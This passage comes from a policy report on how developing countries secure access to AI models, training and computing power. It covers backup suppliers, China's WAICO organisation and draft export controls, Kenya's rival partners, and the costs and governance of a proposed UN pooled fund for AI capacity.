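| Second supplier | Keeps the service running | Works if the order does not reach that supplier |
| Stored open-weight model | Keeps the service running, perhaps less well | Works if the recipient has the hardware |

Some suppliers already promise a minimum period of service. AWS's *Claude Mythos Preview* lists the model's earliest retirement date as April 2027, a year after launch. A recipient could ask for a similar date in any agreement on free access. This would help the recipient plan, but it would not protect against a withdrawal ordered by the supplier's government.

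The right to keep results is especially important to evaluators, because nobody can rerun a disputed test on a model that is no longer available. They should save every prompt, reply and setting on their own machines as they work. The agreement should also let them publish what they have found if access ends partway through a test, so that a company can't suppress an unwelcome result by withdrawing the model.

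A second supplier helps most if it is under a different government's jurisdiction. In June, while Fable was unavailable, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the US government's request, so a customer switching from one American company to the other would not have got OpenAI's newest model either. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend having two independent suppliers, preferably from different producing countries, storing an open-weight model, and regularly practising switching over.

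For the clinic chatbot, the regulator could test and approve a backup model in advance for about $2,700, the price of adding one model to its test. If the main model became unavailable on a Friday night, the clinics could switch to the backup on Monday. Otherwise, nurses would have to use an untested chatbot or go without one.

Contracts cannot control how governments treat one another. Woodward and Rogoyski want dependent states to negotiate for published criteria, advance consultation, remedies and exemptions for allies. Exemptions for allies would help Britain more than Malawi. A poor country might gain more from exemptions based on the type of work, covering hospitals and emergency response teams in any country. Chatham House suggests that countries negotiate as a bloc, since AI companies want customers' trust and stable markets. It also wants the network of AI institutes, to which Kenya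 belongs, to share information about threats during a crisis.

Information may be the most durable form of help a poor state can request. Modern Diplomacy's *Claude Mythos and the Global South's AI Governance Dilemma* (2026) treats early warning as one of the main things developing countries lack. In May, Anthropic reportedly agreed to brief the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors risks to the financial system. Central banks in poor countries could ask for similar briefings on flaws in the software they use. Repairs made after a briefing would stay in place even if the model that found the flaws were later switched off.

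## China's offer to developing countries

No low-income state is known to have access to Anthropic's restricted model, but anyone with enough hardware can download a leading Chinese model. The Chinese government also offers training to developing countries, and Chinese companies sell them data centres and cloud services. In July 2026 China added an international body to this offer, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), headquartered in Shanghai.

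### A new organisation in Shanghai

Twenty-nine countries, including China, signed WAICO's founding agreement on 16 July. 360.ru's *Россия и КНР создали организацию по сотрудничеству в области ИИ* lists all of them, including ten African countries, among them Ethiopia, Kenya and South Africa, as well as Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Pakistan and Russia. None belongs to the G7 or the European Union, as The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China’s AI club* notes. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) reports that eight more countries signed two weeks later: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam. By November the total was 38, according to 曹 and 孙's *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (2026), a report for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua.

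The agreement gives WAICO the broad aims of promoting international cooperation and making sure that AI is "beneficial, safe and fair", according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The RCC, which links communications authorities in former Soviet states, lists three main functions in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026): aligning technical standards, making different systems work together and supporting open-source software. Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* adds that WAICO will help members share technology, coordinate their national strategies and run joint research and education projects.

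None of these summaries gives WAICO's budget or voting rule, though both would reveal more about it than its aims do. If each member has one vote, China has one of 38, and a group of African members could push for more training in their own languages. But if China pays for most projects through voluntary contributions, it can choose which ones go ahead regardless of how members vote. China already hosts the headquarters, and its government is the depositary, which keeps the official text and receives members' ratifications. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, describes WAICO as multilateral in nature but so far devised and carried out by one state.

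WAICO is still setting itself up. China was the first to ratify the agreement, in early November, and Russia accepted it later that month. Klerk.ru reports that the agreement takes effect on 26 November, but it gives the same date for the Russian government's decree, so the date may apply only to the decree.

At the members' first summit, in Beijing, Iran proposed that WAICO establish a department for AI ethics and called for affordable access to computing power and models for all countries, according to Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*. WAICO does not appear to have supplied any computing time, models or training of its own yet.

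### Training, models and data centres

China's clearest promise to developing countries is 5,000 AI training places over five years, or 1,000 a year. President Xi Jinping announced them the day after the signing, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). If all the places went to WAICO's other 37 members, each would get about 27 a year, but Xi offered them to developing countries in general, so the average per country will probably be much lower.

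The value of a training place depends mostly on how long the training lasts. InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026) describes the offer as a mixture of training and seminars. A thousand places on two-week seminars provide about 38 person-years of full-time study, while a thousand places on one-year courses provide 1,000. A regulator could learn what an evaluation is from a two-week seminar, but it would need someone with several months of practice to run one.

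Fudan University in Shanghai has also launched a programme for visiting scholars from developing countries, according to CGTN's *World AI Conference*. Governments can nominate training centres to a United Nations network, which may give states outside WAICO another way to get Chinese courses.

Open-weight models, which come from companies rather than WAICO, are the most useful part of the offer so far. DeepSeek and Alibaba, for example, have released models under licences that let anyone change them and use them commercially. A ministry can use these models without applying, joining anything or reporting back, but it has to find hardware and staff. The largest Chinese models need a cluster that few low-income states own. The companies have commercial reasons to give models away, since a programmer who learns on a free model may later pay for the hosted version.

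China's offer of data centres is mainly commercial. At the Shanghai conference where Xi spoke, Huawei showed the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, which links many of its AI chips for large data centres. Chinese state banks sometimes lend buyers money for such projects. A loan below the market rate is partly a gift, but the borrower usually has to spend it with a Chinese supplier, just as EXIM's borrowers have to buy American technology.

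Suppose a country borrows $100 million to buy a data centre, at 2 per cent interest when other lenders would charge 8 per cent, and repays the whole sum after ten years. It saves $6 million a year in interest, worth about $40 million today. If having to buy from one supplier raises the price by 20 per cent, the country could have bought the same data centre elsewhere for $83 million, which cancels $17 million of the saving. The loan still leaves the country about $23 million better off, provided it needed the data centre.

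| Offer | Provider | Grant, loan or sale | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 training places | Chinese government | Presented as aid; the split of travel and living costs is unclear | Promised over five years |
| Open-weight models | Chinese companies | Free to download, but users pay for hardware | Available |
| Hosted models and cloud services | Chinese companies | Sale | Available |
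| Data centres | Chinese companies, sometimes with state banks | Sale, sometimes with a loan | Agreed country by country |
| WAICO's own projects | WAICO and its members | Not announced | Not yet running |

### Little for safety testing

Very little of this offer is for safety testing. WAICO's aims include safe AI, but neither RCC nor Klerk.ru lists testing among WAICO's functions, and China has not said how many of the 5,000 training places will cover evaluation. If one in 20 did, that would be 50 people a year for the whole developing world. Xinhua's *Action Plan on Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which China published a year before WAICO's launch, does call for systems to test and evaluate AI risks, so training people in evaluation would fit China's stated policy.

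WAICO's supporters see its emphasis on development as a strength. *When the South Writes Its Own AI Rules* (Xiong, 2026) contrasts WAICO with the Global Partnership on AI, which Canada, France and other mostly rich countries launched in 2020. Xiong thinks the partnership leans towards frontier risks and safety standards, and argues that a state that cannot yet build or run AI systems first needs the means to do so. This argument is reasonable but incomplete, because a ministry running its first chatbot needs to know from the first day whether the chatbot's advice is safe.

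The free models make this more urgent. In *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models* (2025), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tried a common jailbreaking technique on DeepSeek's most secure model at the time. The model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models in the same test. The centre is part of a government that wants to sell American AI, and DeepSeek has since released newer models. But a clinic that downloads an open-weight model has to supply its own filters and cannot assume the developer has built in adequate safeguards.

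Open weights also make testing easier, because Kenya's AI safety institute would not need permission to run its Kiswahili prompts through a Chinese model. China could therefore add a great deal to its offer at little expense by paying for local test sets and for people to mark the replies.

### The draft export controls

In October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. The draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or scientific papers and offers simpler licensing for other open-source exports, as AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse.

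The effect of the controls on a recipient depends on how it uses a model. Suppose a health ministry downloaded an open-weight model this year for its clinic chatbot. The controls should not affect that model because it is already public, and the ministry can keep using its copy.

Access to the next version is less certain. If the developer publishes it openly, the simpler licensing may apply, though officials could in principle still delay or refuse a licence. If the developer keeps the model closed and installs it in the ministry's own data centre, it may need a full licence, because the draft covers deploying restricted models abroad. The draft does not cover access through a website or programming interface, so the ministry could use the model that way without a licence, but it would then depend on the developer's servers.

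Recipients can therefore rely on the models they already have more than on a steady supply of better ones. An old model may remain good enough for years to sort supply records, but defending against cyberattacks requires one that keeps up with the attackers. The final list may differ from the draft. Until it takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). This uncertainty is another reason to store a copy of a model now, with its licence and the software that runs it.

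The draft also weakens one of China's arguments. In July Xi spoke against stretching the idea of national security in AI, a clear criticism of American export controls. Three months later China was preparing controls of its own. They are milder than the American order that shut down Fable, because they would not cover online services or anything already public, but a recipient now has to watch for decisions by both governments.

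### Equal cooperation or influence

Chinese officials present the offer as cooperation among equals. Xi called WAICO a response to "the call of the Global South", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, told the same conference that every nation needs a seat at the table, and Kazakhstan's president praised China's leadership. The Fudan scholar Shen Yi set out the idea behind WAICO in Shanghai, and Xiong describes it as a move from letting countries use a finished product to building skills and infrastructure with them.

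This aim is attractive to states that have had no part in designing the systems they use. Recipients can judge how far China keeps to it by who teaches the courses, who runs the data centres after five years, and whether members can choose projects China did not propose.

Critics worry about surveillance technology. Steven Feldstein's *The Global Expansion of AI Surveillance* (2019) found that Chinese companies supplied such technology to 63 countries and American companies to 32, and that Chinese firms' offers often came with low-interest loans. The same year, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Huawei employees had helped officials spy on political opponents in Uganda and in Zambia, which is now a WAICO member. Huawei denied the allegation.

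These cases involved cameras, telephone networks and spyware sold or serviced years before WAICO existed, so they are poor evidence against a data science course or a model that anyone can download. They are much better evidence about a "smart city" contract that includes facial recognition. If the recipient's government also wants the surveillance, a different supplier would not protect its citizens, but a court or regulator with the power to inspect the system might.

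The other worry is that members will owe China their diplomatic support. Magliveras notes a suggestion that China will use WAICO's work to influence UN discussions, though this remains to be seen. Magliveras also says WAICO may adopt legally binding principles, which the UN's current AI initiatives cannot produce. If WAICO's technical standards followed the designs of Chinese companies, members could find it harder to buy from anyone else, even if they had never promised to buy from those companies.

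Brazil, Senegal and Serbia have joined both WAICO and the Global Partnership on AI, so membership alone does not show which side a country is on. China does not present WAICO as exclusive, and its ambassador in Washington invited the United States to join before the November summit in Shenzhen, according to UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico organization*. The article also reports that observers see WAICO as a competitor to Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure supplies of chips and AI.

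Recipients have practical reasons to accept help from several providers. American models are stronger, but Chinese models are usually cheaper and harder to withdraw. Few poor countries can get enough money, training and computing power from one provider.

### Kenya's two sets of partners

Kenya signed the WAICO agreement in July 2026. That same month, the network its AI safety institute belongs to, which includes the United States and Britain but not China, met in Seoul. Kenya had already turned to technology suppliers from several countries. In 2019 it agreed a deal for Huawei to build a data centre and smart-city systems at Konza, a planned technology city. The deal was worth 17.5 billion shillings, then about $170 million, and came with a low-interest Chinese loan. In 2024 Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 announced a $1 billion package for Kenya that included a geothermal-powered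 data centre.

Rival offers should give Kenya some bargaining power. The American export programme favours contested markets, so a Chinese bid for a Kenyan contract could lead to a better American bid. Kenya could ask both sides for local training, a cap on later prices and the right to publish test results. It does not appear to have used the competition to win such terms yet, and its threat to choose a rival bidder will be credible only if it could manage with that bidder's offer.

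Kenya therefore needs to know how good each alternative is. At the prices assumed earlier, adding a Chinese and an American model to an existing test of the clinic chatbot would cost about $5,400. If one model did much worse in Kiswahili, as happened in the joint tests, Kenya could reject that offer or demand improvements before signing.

Kenya risks ending up with two sets of equipment that do not work together. Programs written for Nvidia's chips usually need changes before they run on Huawei's, and staff trained on one have to learn the other. Two clusters of the size imagined for Cape Town would cost about $940,000 a year to run, and engineers could not easily combine them for a single large job.

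Political restrictions can add to the technical problem. The American programme bars Chinese subcontractors, so Kenya could not ask Huawei's team at Konza to maintain an American package. In May 2025 the US Commerce Department warned that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips could break American export rules. Sharing American chips with other WAICO members would also be difficult, because they include Iran and Russia.

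Combining models from different suppliers is easier than combining machines. With portable software, the clinics can use an American service for most questions and keep a stored Chinese model as a backup. RCC lists interoperability among WAICO's main functions, which would help the clinics if it covered American products as well as Chinese ones.

Kenya can already require both sets of suppliers to export patients' records and system logs in the same open formats, and it can write this into each contract while the other bidder is still interested. For the most expensive equipment, it may do better to choose one supplier through truly competitive bidding than to accept a cluster from each.

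## The United Nations proposal for a pooled fund

The United Nations has proposed a pooled fund, in which many donors would pay into one account and a committee would share out the money under common rules. Without one, a government that gets its chips from one country and its training from another has to negotiate with both. A UN advisory body recommended such a fund in September 2024 to "put a floor under the AI divide". Secretary-General António Guterres set out a design in July 2025 in financing report A/79/966. By early December 2026 the fund did not exist, and no donor appeared to have publicly promised it any money.

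### Five tiers and a minimum

The United Nations report bases the fund's design on the idea that countries at different stages need different kinds of finance, and it sorts them into five tiers of AI maturity.

| Tier | Typical position | Main steps to the next tier |
|---|---|---|
| 0, "AI nascent" | Little expertise, unreliable power and internet, few usable datasets | Minimum AI capacity, a national strategy and a national AI centre |
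| 1, "AI experimenters" | Basic computing in universities or ministries, pilots in health or farming | More computing, a few priority sectors, wider training |
| 2, "AI ready" | National data centres or mid-sized clusters, some start-ups | Larger infrastructure, money for start-ups, laws on privacy and security |
| 3, "AI-enabled" | AI in wide use, stable power, a skilled workforce | The ability to train large models |
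| 4, "AI developers" | Builds its own leading models | None |

The fund would concentrate on tier 0 and help some countries in tier 1, since private investors rarely lend to either group.

Its aim for a tier 0 country is what the report calls "minimum irreducible AI capacity", a basic level of skills, compute, data and models, along with a national strategy and links to other countries. With these, a ministry could try out AI in a public service, officials could write better-informed laws, and universities could keep some graduates who would otherwise emigrate. The compute could be a small local installation plus rented cloud time.

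According to the report, this minimum will probably be similar in size everywhere, at least at first. That makes sense for hiring evaluators, since a small country needs nearly as many as a large one to test the same chatbot, but less sense for language work. Ethiopia has more than 80 languages and Tuvalu has very few, so the same sum would cover a much smaller share of Ethiopia's needs.

None of the five tiers depends on whether a country can test an AI system for safety. A state could reach tier 3, with AI throughout its hospitals and tax offices, without independently examining any of it. This happens in rich countries too. *UN Panel Urges Global South Countries to build AI Systems* (Boechat, 2026) cites OECD figures that 83 per cent of member countries have a body responsible for AI in the public sector, but only 39 per cent require a risk assessment before the government starts using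 a system.

### Who would control the money

An administrative agent would hold the money, and a steering committee of donors, UN bodies, recipients' representatives and others would guide its use. Independent technical panels would assess each proposal. A separate advisory group would give smaller donors and civil society a say, "without undue preponderance of commercial interests". Recipients would apply with a plan, a budget and goals. The fund would close once the fund's goals had been met.

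Several parts of this design deal with the risks of taking a gift from a single provider, though none removes a risk completely.

| Risk | What the design offers | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Lock-in | Cash, which a recipient can spend with more than one supplier | The report does not rule out tied contributions |
| Withdrawal | Many donors, so one can leave without ending the programme | A very large donor could still do serious damage by leaving |
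| Conflict of interest | Technical panels independent of the donors' products | The panels judge proposals, not the finished systems |
| Imported priorities | Projects that recipients request and own | Donors sit on the committee, and the report does not say how many seats recipients get |
| Running costs | Grants that allow some long-term planning | The fund is temporary |

The more evenly donors contribute, the better the fund can withstand one of them leaving. If ten donors gave equal amounts and one left, the fund would lose 10 per cent of its income. If one donor had given half, its departure would be about as harmful as losing a sole provider, and the committee would probably avoid offending it.

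Running costs are the weakest part of the proposal. According to the report, countries that reach tier 1 should find it easier to get development finance, but much of that finance comes as loans. Suppose a country received $33 million over four years and spent half of it on salaries, electricity and other regular costs. When the fund closed, the country would have to borrow about $4 million a year or take it from its own budget. The cluster in Cape Town has the same problem on a smaller scale.

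The fund would also publish too little about its spending. It would make contributions and decisions public and commission independent evaluations, but its financial reports would give only overall spending. A journalist in Malawi might learn that the fund had approved a national AI centre but not be able to find out how much of the money went to consultants.

The matching service for companies' gifts would run alongside the fund, and a coordination platform would bring donors together every three months to compare plans. The platform could also run a shared hub for judging projects, so if one donor found that a training course taught people very little, the others could avoid paying for it. Recipients of credits through the matching service would still need a written limit on later prices.

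### Where $3 billion would come from

The report puts the fund's initial size at $1 billion to $3 billion, enough to help a group of countries move from tier 0 to tier 1 in two to four years. Governments and foundations would provide most of it. Large technology companies could add a voluntary levy of 0.01 to 0.05 per cent on the value of their transactions.

The levy would be 10 to 50 cents on a $1,000 purchase. To raise $3 billion, the companies would need $6 trillion in transactions at the higher rate or $30 trillion at the lower one. If the companies that joined together had $2 trillion in transactions a year, the levy would raise $200 million to $1 billion a year. Reaching $3 billion would then take three to 15 years, and even three years is most of the fund's planned life.

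The report's model is a charge on airline tickets that has raised more than $2.5 billion since 2006 for Unitaid, an organisation that pays for medicines and tests in poorer countries. That is about $130 million a year, and at that rate raising $3 billion would take 23 years. Governments such as France's made the airline charge compulsory, but a technology company could leave a voluntary scheme whenever its profits fell. A company that stayed in would pay for something that also benefits its rivals.

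Donors could make the money available sooner by copying vaccine bonds. Governments make legally binding promises to pay over 10 to 20 years. The World Bank sells bonds backed by those promises and passes the proceeds to Gavi, which buys vaccines for poorer countries. The governments' payments later repay the bondholders. The bonds nearly doubled Gavi's funding in their first five years.

If donors wanted $3 billion for AI at once and investors charged 4 per cent interest, the donors would pay about $220 million a year for 20 years, or $4.4 billion in total. The extra $1.4 billion in interest may be worth paying when the money buys vaccines, because a child vaccinated today can be protected for life. It is harder to justify for GPUs, because donors would still be paying for the first set after recipients had replaced it three times.

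The report suggests using bonds for data centres, but they would suit the buildings and power lines better than the chips. They could also pay for test sets and local-language data, which keep much of their value if updated. The best feature of the vaccine scheme may be its binding promise, which a new government can't cancel as easily as an aid programme. Donors could make such promises without issuing bonds.

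The UN counts 92 member states as vulnerable because they are least developed countries, landlocked developing countries or small island developing states. The table shows what each state would get if the fund were split equally among all 92 or among a smaller group.

| States sharing the money | Share of $1 billion | Share of $3 billion |
|---|---|---|
| All 92 | $10.9 million | $32.6 million |
| The 48 outside Africa | $20.8 million | $62.5 million |
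| A first group of 20 | $50 million | $150 million |

An equal share of about $33 million, spread over two to four years, is half what the British AI institute had for 2025 alone, but more than five times the budget of the Cape Town project. The fund would not divide its money equally, and it should not, because that share would come to about $3,000 a person in Tuvalu and 25 cents in Ethiopia. The UN's list of small island states also includes Singapore, which already gives away testing software.

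### Whether capacity can be measured well enough to pay for it

One option in the report is to pay countries when they reach agreed targets. The model is the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, which has disbursed more than $65 billion since 2002. That is about $2.8 billion a year, nearly as much as the AI fund is meant to raise in total. National committees design the health programmes, independent experts review them, and later payments depend partly on results. The Global Fund also has an inspector general who investigates misuse of money. The report does not list this among the features an AI fund should copy, although a fund that pays for expensive, easily resold chips would need one.

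Payment by results works fairly well in health because many of the results can be counted. A clinic can record how many people are taking HIV medicine, and a laboratory can check whether the treatment is working. The report's possible targets for AI, listed in connection with debt relief, include installing a minimum amount of compute, training a set number of professionals and writing a national strategy by a deadline. A government could meet all three by installing GPUs that nobody uses, running a short online course and hiring consultants to write the strategy.

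The UN's own scientific panel has since pointed to this weakness. The UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building* summarises the panel's view that counts of compute, models and trainees are an incomplete measure of capacity, because countries also need expertise, relevant data, working institutions and the ability to evaluate AI.

Even a simple count can mislead. A Saudi training scheme for women reported 29,000 registrations, 6,000 graduates from 86 countries and a completion rate of 89 per cent, according to Digital Watch's *Panel Discussion AI & Cybersecurity* (2026). But 6,000 is only 21 per cent of 29,000, so the completion rate must exclude most of the people who registered. They may have signed up for a later course or never started. A fund that paid by completion rate would first have to define who is included in the rate. It would also have to decide whether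 someone who finishes the scheme's 26-hour course, which leads to a Microsoft certificate, counts as an AI professional.

The report's evidence for training has a similar problem. It credits a German government course for officials with great success because more than 87 per cent of graduates "have implemented national AI strategies within 18 months". Governments, not individual graduates, implement national strategies, so it is unclear what the figure counts. Many of the graduates' governments were probably already writing a strategy, which may be why they sent someone on the course.

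A practical exam would be a better measure of testing capacity. Examiners could give a national team 500 replies from a clinic chatbot, 50 of which local doctors had already judged dangerous. Finding 40 of the 50 would show a useful skill, but the examiners would also have to count false alarms, since a team could find all 50 by marking every reply as dangerous. They could repeat the exam two years later with new replies to see whether the team had improved.

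Such an exam cannot show whether anyone acts on a bad result. The fund could pay when a regulator publishes a complete test and the ministry responds in writing, whatever the response is. Paying regulators for each system they suspend would encourage needless suspensions.

Payment by result also moves risk to the recipient. If 30 per cent of a $33 million grant depended on targets, a country that missed them would lose almost $10 million and might have to dismiss the people it had just trained. The United Nations report accepts that ordinary grants give tier 0 countries more stability. The fund could therefore pay salaries in advance and use results only to award a small bonus or decide whether to renew a grant.

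### From New Delhi to a network of 27 centres

Guterres asked for the money in February 2026 at the AI summit in New Delhi. "Our target is $3 billion," he said, adding that this was less than 1 per cent of one technology company's yearly revenue, according to UN Geneva's *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund*. The comparison is true only of the very few companies with revenue above $300 billion, but the point about scale is fair. Nvidia's gift to British researchers is worth $50 million a year, so the target is 60 times that amount.

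While the fund still needed donors, a cheaper part of the plan went ahead. The report had invited governments to set up centres that would help one another build AI skills. Saudi Arabia and Kenya had brought the first countries together, and by the New Delhi summit 14 countries had nominated institutions. The centres fill in an "offer sheet" listing the services they can provide, which is a simple version of the matching service.

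The network formally began in Geneva on 5 July 2026, when representatives of 19 countries and organisations signed its cooperation framework, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *UN-promoted global AI network established in Geneva* (2026). The Emirati state news agency WAM (2026) reported that it had 27 centres in five regions by late November. Its plans include training courses, open computing infrastructure and knowledge sharing.

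China had a large part in setting up the network. Fudan University in Shanghai reports that one of its centres led work on the temporary secretariat and the detailed rules. Senegal and India helped lead the preparations. China therefore has some influence over a UN-backed body as well as WAICO, but it has less control over the network, which governs itself and includes German, Indian and Brazilian institutions. The network may also give a small state access to Chinese courses without joining a Chinese-led organisation.

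The network is short of long-term money. HIIG's *AI Capacity-Building* describes a project by the first German member, a Berlin research institute, to help civil society groups in sub-Saharan Africa contribute to AI laws. Germany's aid agency is funding it for ten months, until March 2027. An African group that starts drafting comments on a bill in January could lose its adviser before parliament votes.

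### The Bridgetown summit

The Barbados summit, which Guterres and Mottley hosted in Bridgetown on 23 November 2026, produced two proposals relevant to the fund, though it is best known for Mottley's demand for a shut-off right.

The first is a common framework for managing AI risks, which Guterres asked governments to develop within a year. According to allAfrica, it would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency, independent evaluation of advanced models and support for countries that need help with these measures. Gill, the UN's technology envoy, said "it's not a treaty, it's not regulation" (Global Issues, *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond*, 2026). Countries would use the framework to build their own safety institutions.

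Common testing methods would let a fund test more systems with the same money. If Kenya and Tanzania used the same instructions for scoring Kiswahili replies, each could rely on the other's results and test different systems. At the moment they could easily pay twice for the same work or get results that they cannot compare.

Participants also proposed that governments, companies and charities give every country a basic level of computing power through regional pools of GPUs, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) records similar earlier proposals for global compute funds and for an "AI commons" that countries would share.

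Sharing would avoid much of the waste from idle machines. If seven small countries would each use a 64-GPU cluster 10 per cent of the time, one shared cluster could do all their work at 70 per cent use. Based on the cost estimate for Cape Town, the shared cluster would cost about $1.2 million a year, including money set aside for new servers, compared with about $8 million for seven separate clusters.

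Servers for five pools of 512 GPUs, one for each of the network's regions, would take up less than 5 per cent of a $3 billion fund. The pools would need 320 servers, which would cost $144 million at $450,000 each. Buildings, power and staff would add to that cost. At 70 per cent use, a single pool would provide 3.1 million GPU hours a year, more than the 2.5 million that Shikoh Gitau said all of Africa needs.

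Agreeing on the rules would be harder than buying the servers. The host country's government could cut off its neighbours in a dispute, as the US government cut off foreign users of Fable. Members would need a written right to a fixed number of GPU hours, and perhaps a second site in another country. They would also have to agree whether patients' records may cross borders. Small islands with expensive electricity might do better to rent cloud time, using the pool only to bargain for it jointly.

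The summit's closing statement, the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, asks governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in poorer countries' AI capacity. UN officials had expected pledges. The statement repeats the fund's goal of about $3 billion but names no donors and makes no firm financial commitments, according to Berliner Zeitung.

Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so a new Secretary-General will have to decide how hard to push for the money. Gill told Goldberg that governments could act on the summit's ideas at three meetings in 2027: a UN dialogue in New York in May, a Swiss AI summit in June and the G20 summit in Manchester in December.

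### Objections to another fund

Many AI funds have already been announced. In 2025 an African summit resolved to create one worth $60 billion, 20 times the UN's target, and the European Union launched a €200 billion investment plan, mostly for Europe. The United Nations report warns that such announcements can lead to duplicate administration and competition between funds. It also criticizes some for not identifying a source of money.

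The UN replies that the existing plans leave gaps. Even if the African fund reached every country on the continent, 48 vulnerable states elsewhere might get nothing from the recent announcements. The UN's existing Joint SDG Fund pays for development projects and has a section for digital work. But according to the advisory body, that fund has limited AI expertise and does not always pay governments or other bodies outside the UN directly.

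This is a good argument for a pool of money with different rules, but a weaker one for a separate organisation. Donors could open an AI section within the existing fund, hire specialists for it and let it pay national institutions. That would be quicker than creating a new body, and the section would be easier to close if nobody contributed. The UN's own proposal has gone 17 months without a named donor, so the complaint about unfunded announcements now applies to it too.

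Indebted countries may have better uses for their money than AI. globaldevpod makes this point in *Can AI do in a decade what might otherwise take a century?*, an interview with Gaurav Nayyar, who directed the World Bank's 2026 report on AI. Schools with good software still need good teachers, and clinics still need staff. About two billion people were offline in 2026 and could not use a chatbot.

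Nayyar replies that AI can help most where skilled people are scarce, for example by supporting a nurse in a clinic without a specialist. A grant also doesn't add to a country's debt. But aid budgets are limited, and a donor that gives $30 million to an AI fund may take it from vaccines. The objection therefore depends on whether the money is added to existing aid, which donors could show by publishing what they cut. It is much stronger against paying for a new data centre than against paying to test software that a health ministry already uses, because patients are already exposed to that software's mistakes.

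An article in Tech Policy Press argues that UN plans for building AI capacity depend on private investment and expertise, and so risk making poorer countries more dependent on the firms that already dominate AI. The fund's proposed advisory group is a modest safeguard against this because it can only advise. The fund could do more by accepting companies' contributions only in cash and limiting each company to, say, 5 per cent of the fund's income.

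American politics is another obstacle. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council in September that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). A voluntary fund would not govern anyone, so the US government could tolerate it without contributing. Other governments could start the fund without the United States, but raising money from American companies would be harder if the White House disapproved.

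### How much is for safety testing

The UN report reserves no money for safety testing, though a recipient could ask for money to test systems. It calls for countries to have the conditions for "safe experimentation", and in its German example, officials learn to assess the effects of algorithms. Otherwise, it is mainly about helping countries build and use AI.

UN officials have since given testing much more attention. In its November brief, the scientific panel advises countries to test models in local languages and dialects before using them in public services. Guterres said in Bridgetown that countries should be able to test AI in their own settings, and Gill wants to make the case for spending more on national evaluation capacity. They have not said how much of the $3 billion should go to testing.

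The share would not have to be large. Suppose each of the 92 states employed five evaluators at $45,000 a year and ran ten tests a year at $20,000 each. That would cost $425,000 a year per state, or $156 million for all of them over four years. This is about 5 per cent of a $3 billion fund, but nearly 16 per cent of a $1 billion one. Some of the smallest states would do better to share a team.

Language work could cost even less. Vukosi Marivate, a member of the scientific panel, says that more than 1,000 languages already have the foundations to catch up. Adding one language to the four-model test of the clinic chatbot would cost about $5,600 at the prices assumed earlier, so adding 1,000 would cost $5.6 million, or 0.2 per cent of the fund. The real cost would be higher, because some languages have few translators and even fewer doctors who speak them, but it would still be small compared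 with the cost of computing. Any country could also reuse the test sets.

According to Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026), the panel also found that data and the rules for managing them have the highest reuse value of anything countries can invest in, but currently attract the least investment. Donors who prefer visible projects, such as a new building or computing cluster, may be slow to pay for 500 carefully marked questions in Hausa.

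The steering committee could correct for this by requiring that an independent team test each AI system bought with the fund's money, in the languages its users speak, before it serves the public. A country that used its $33 million grant to introduce ten systems would spend about $200,000, or 0.6 per cent of the grant, on the first round of tests.
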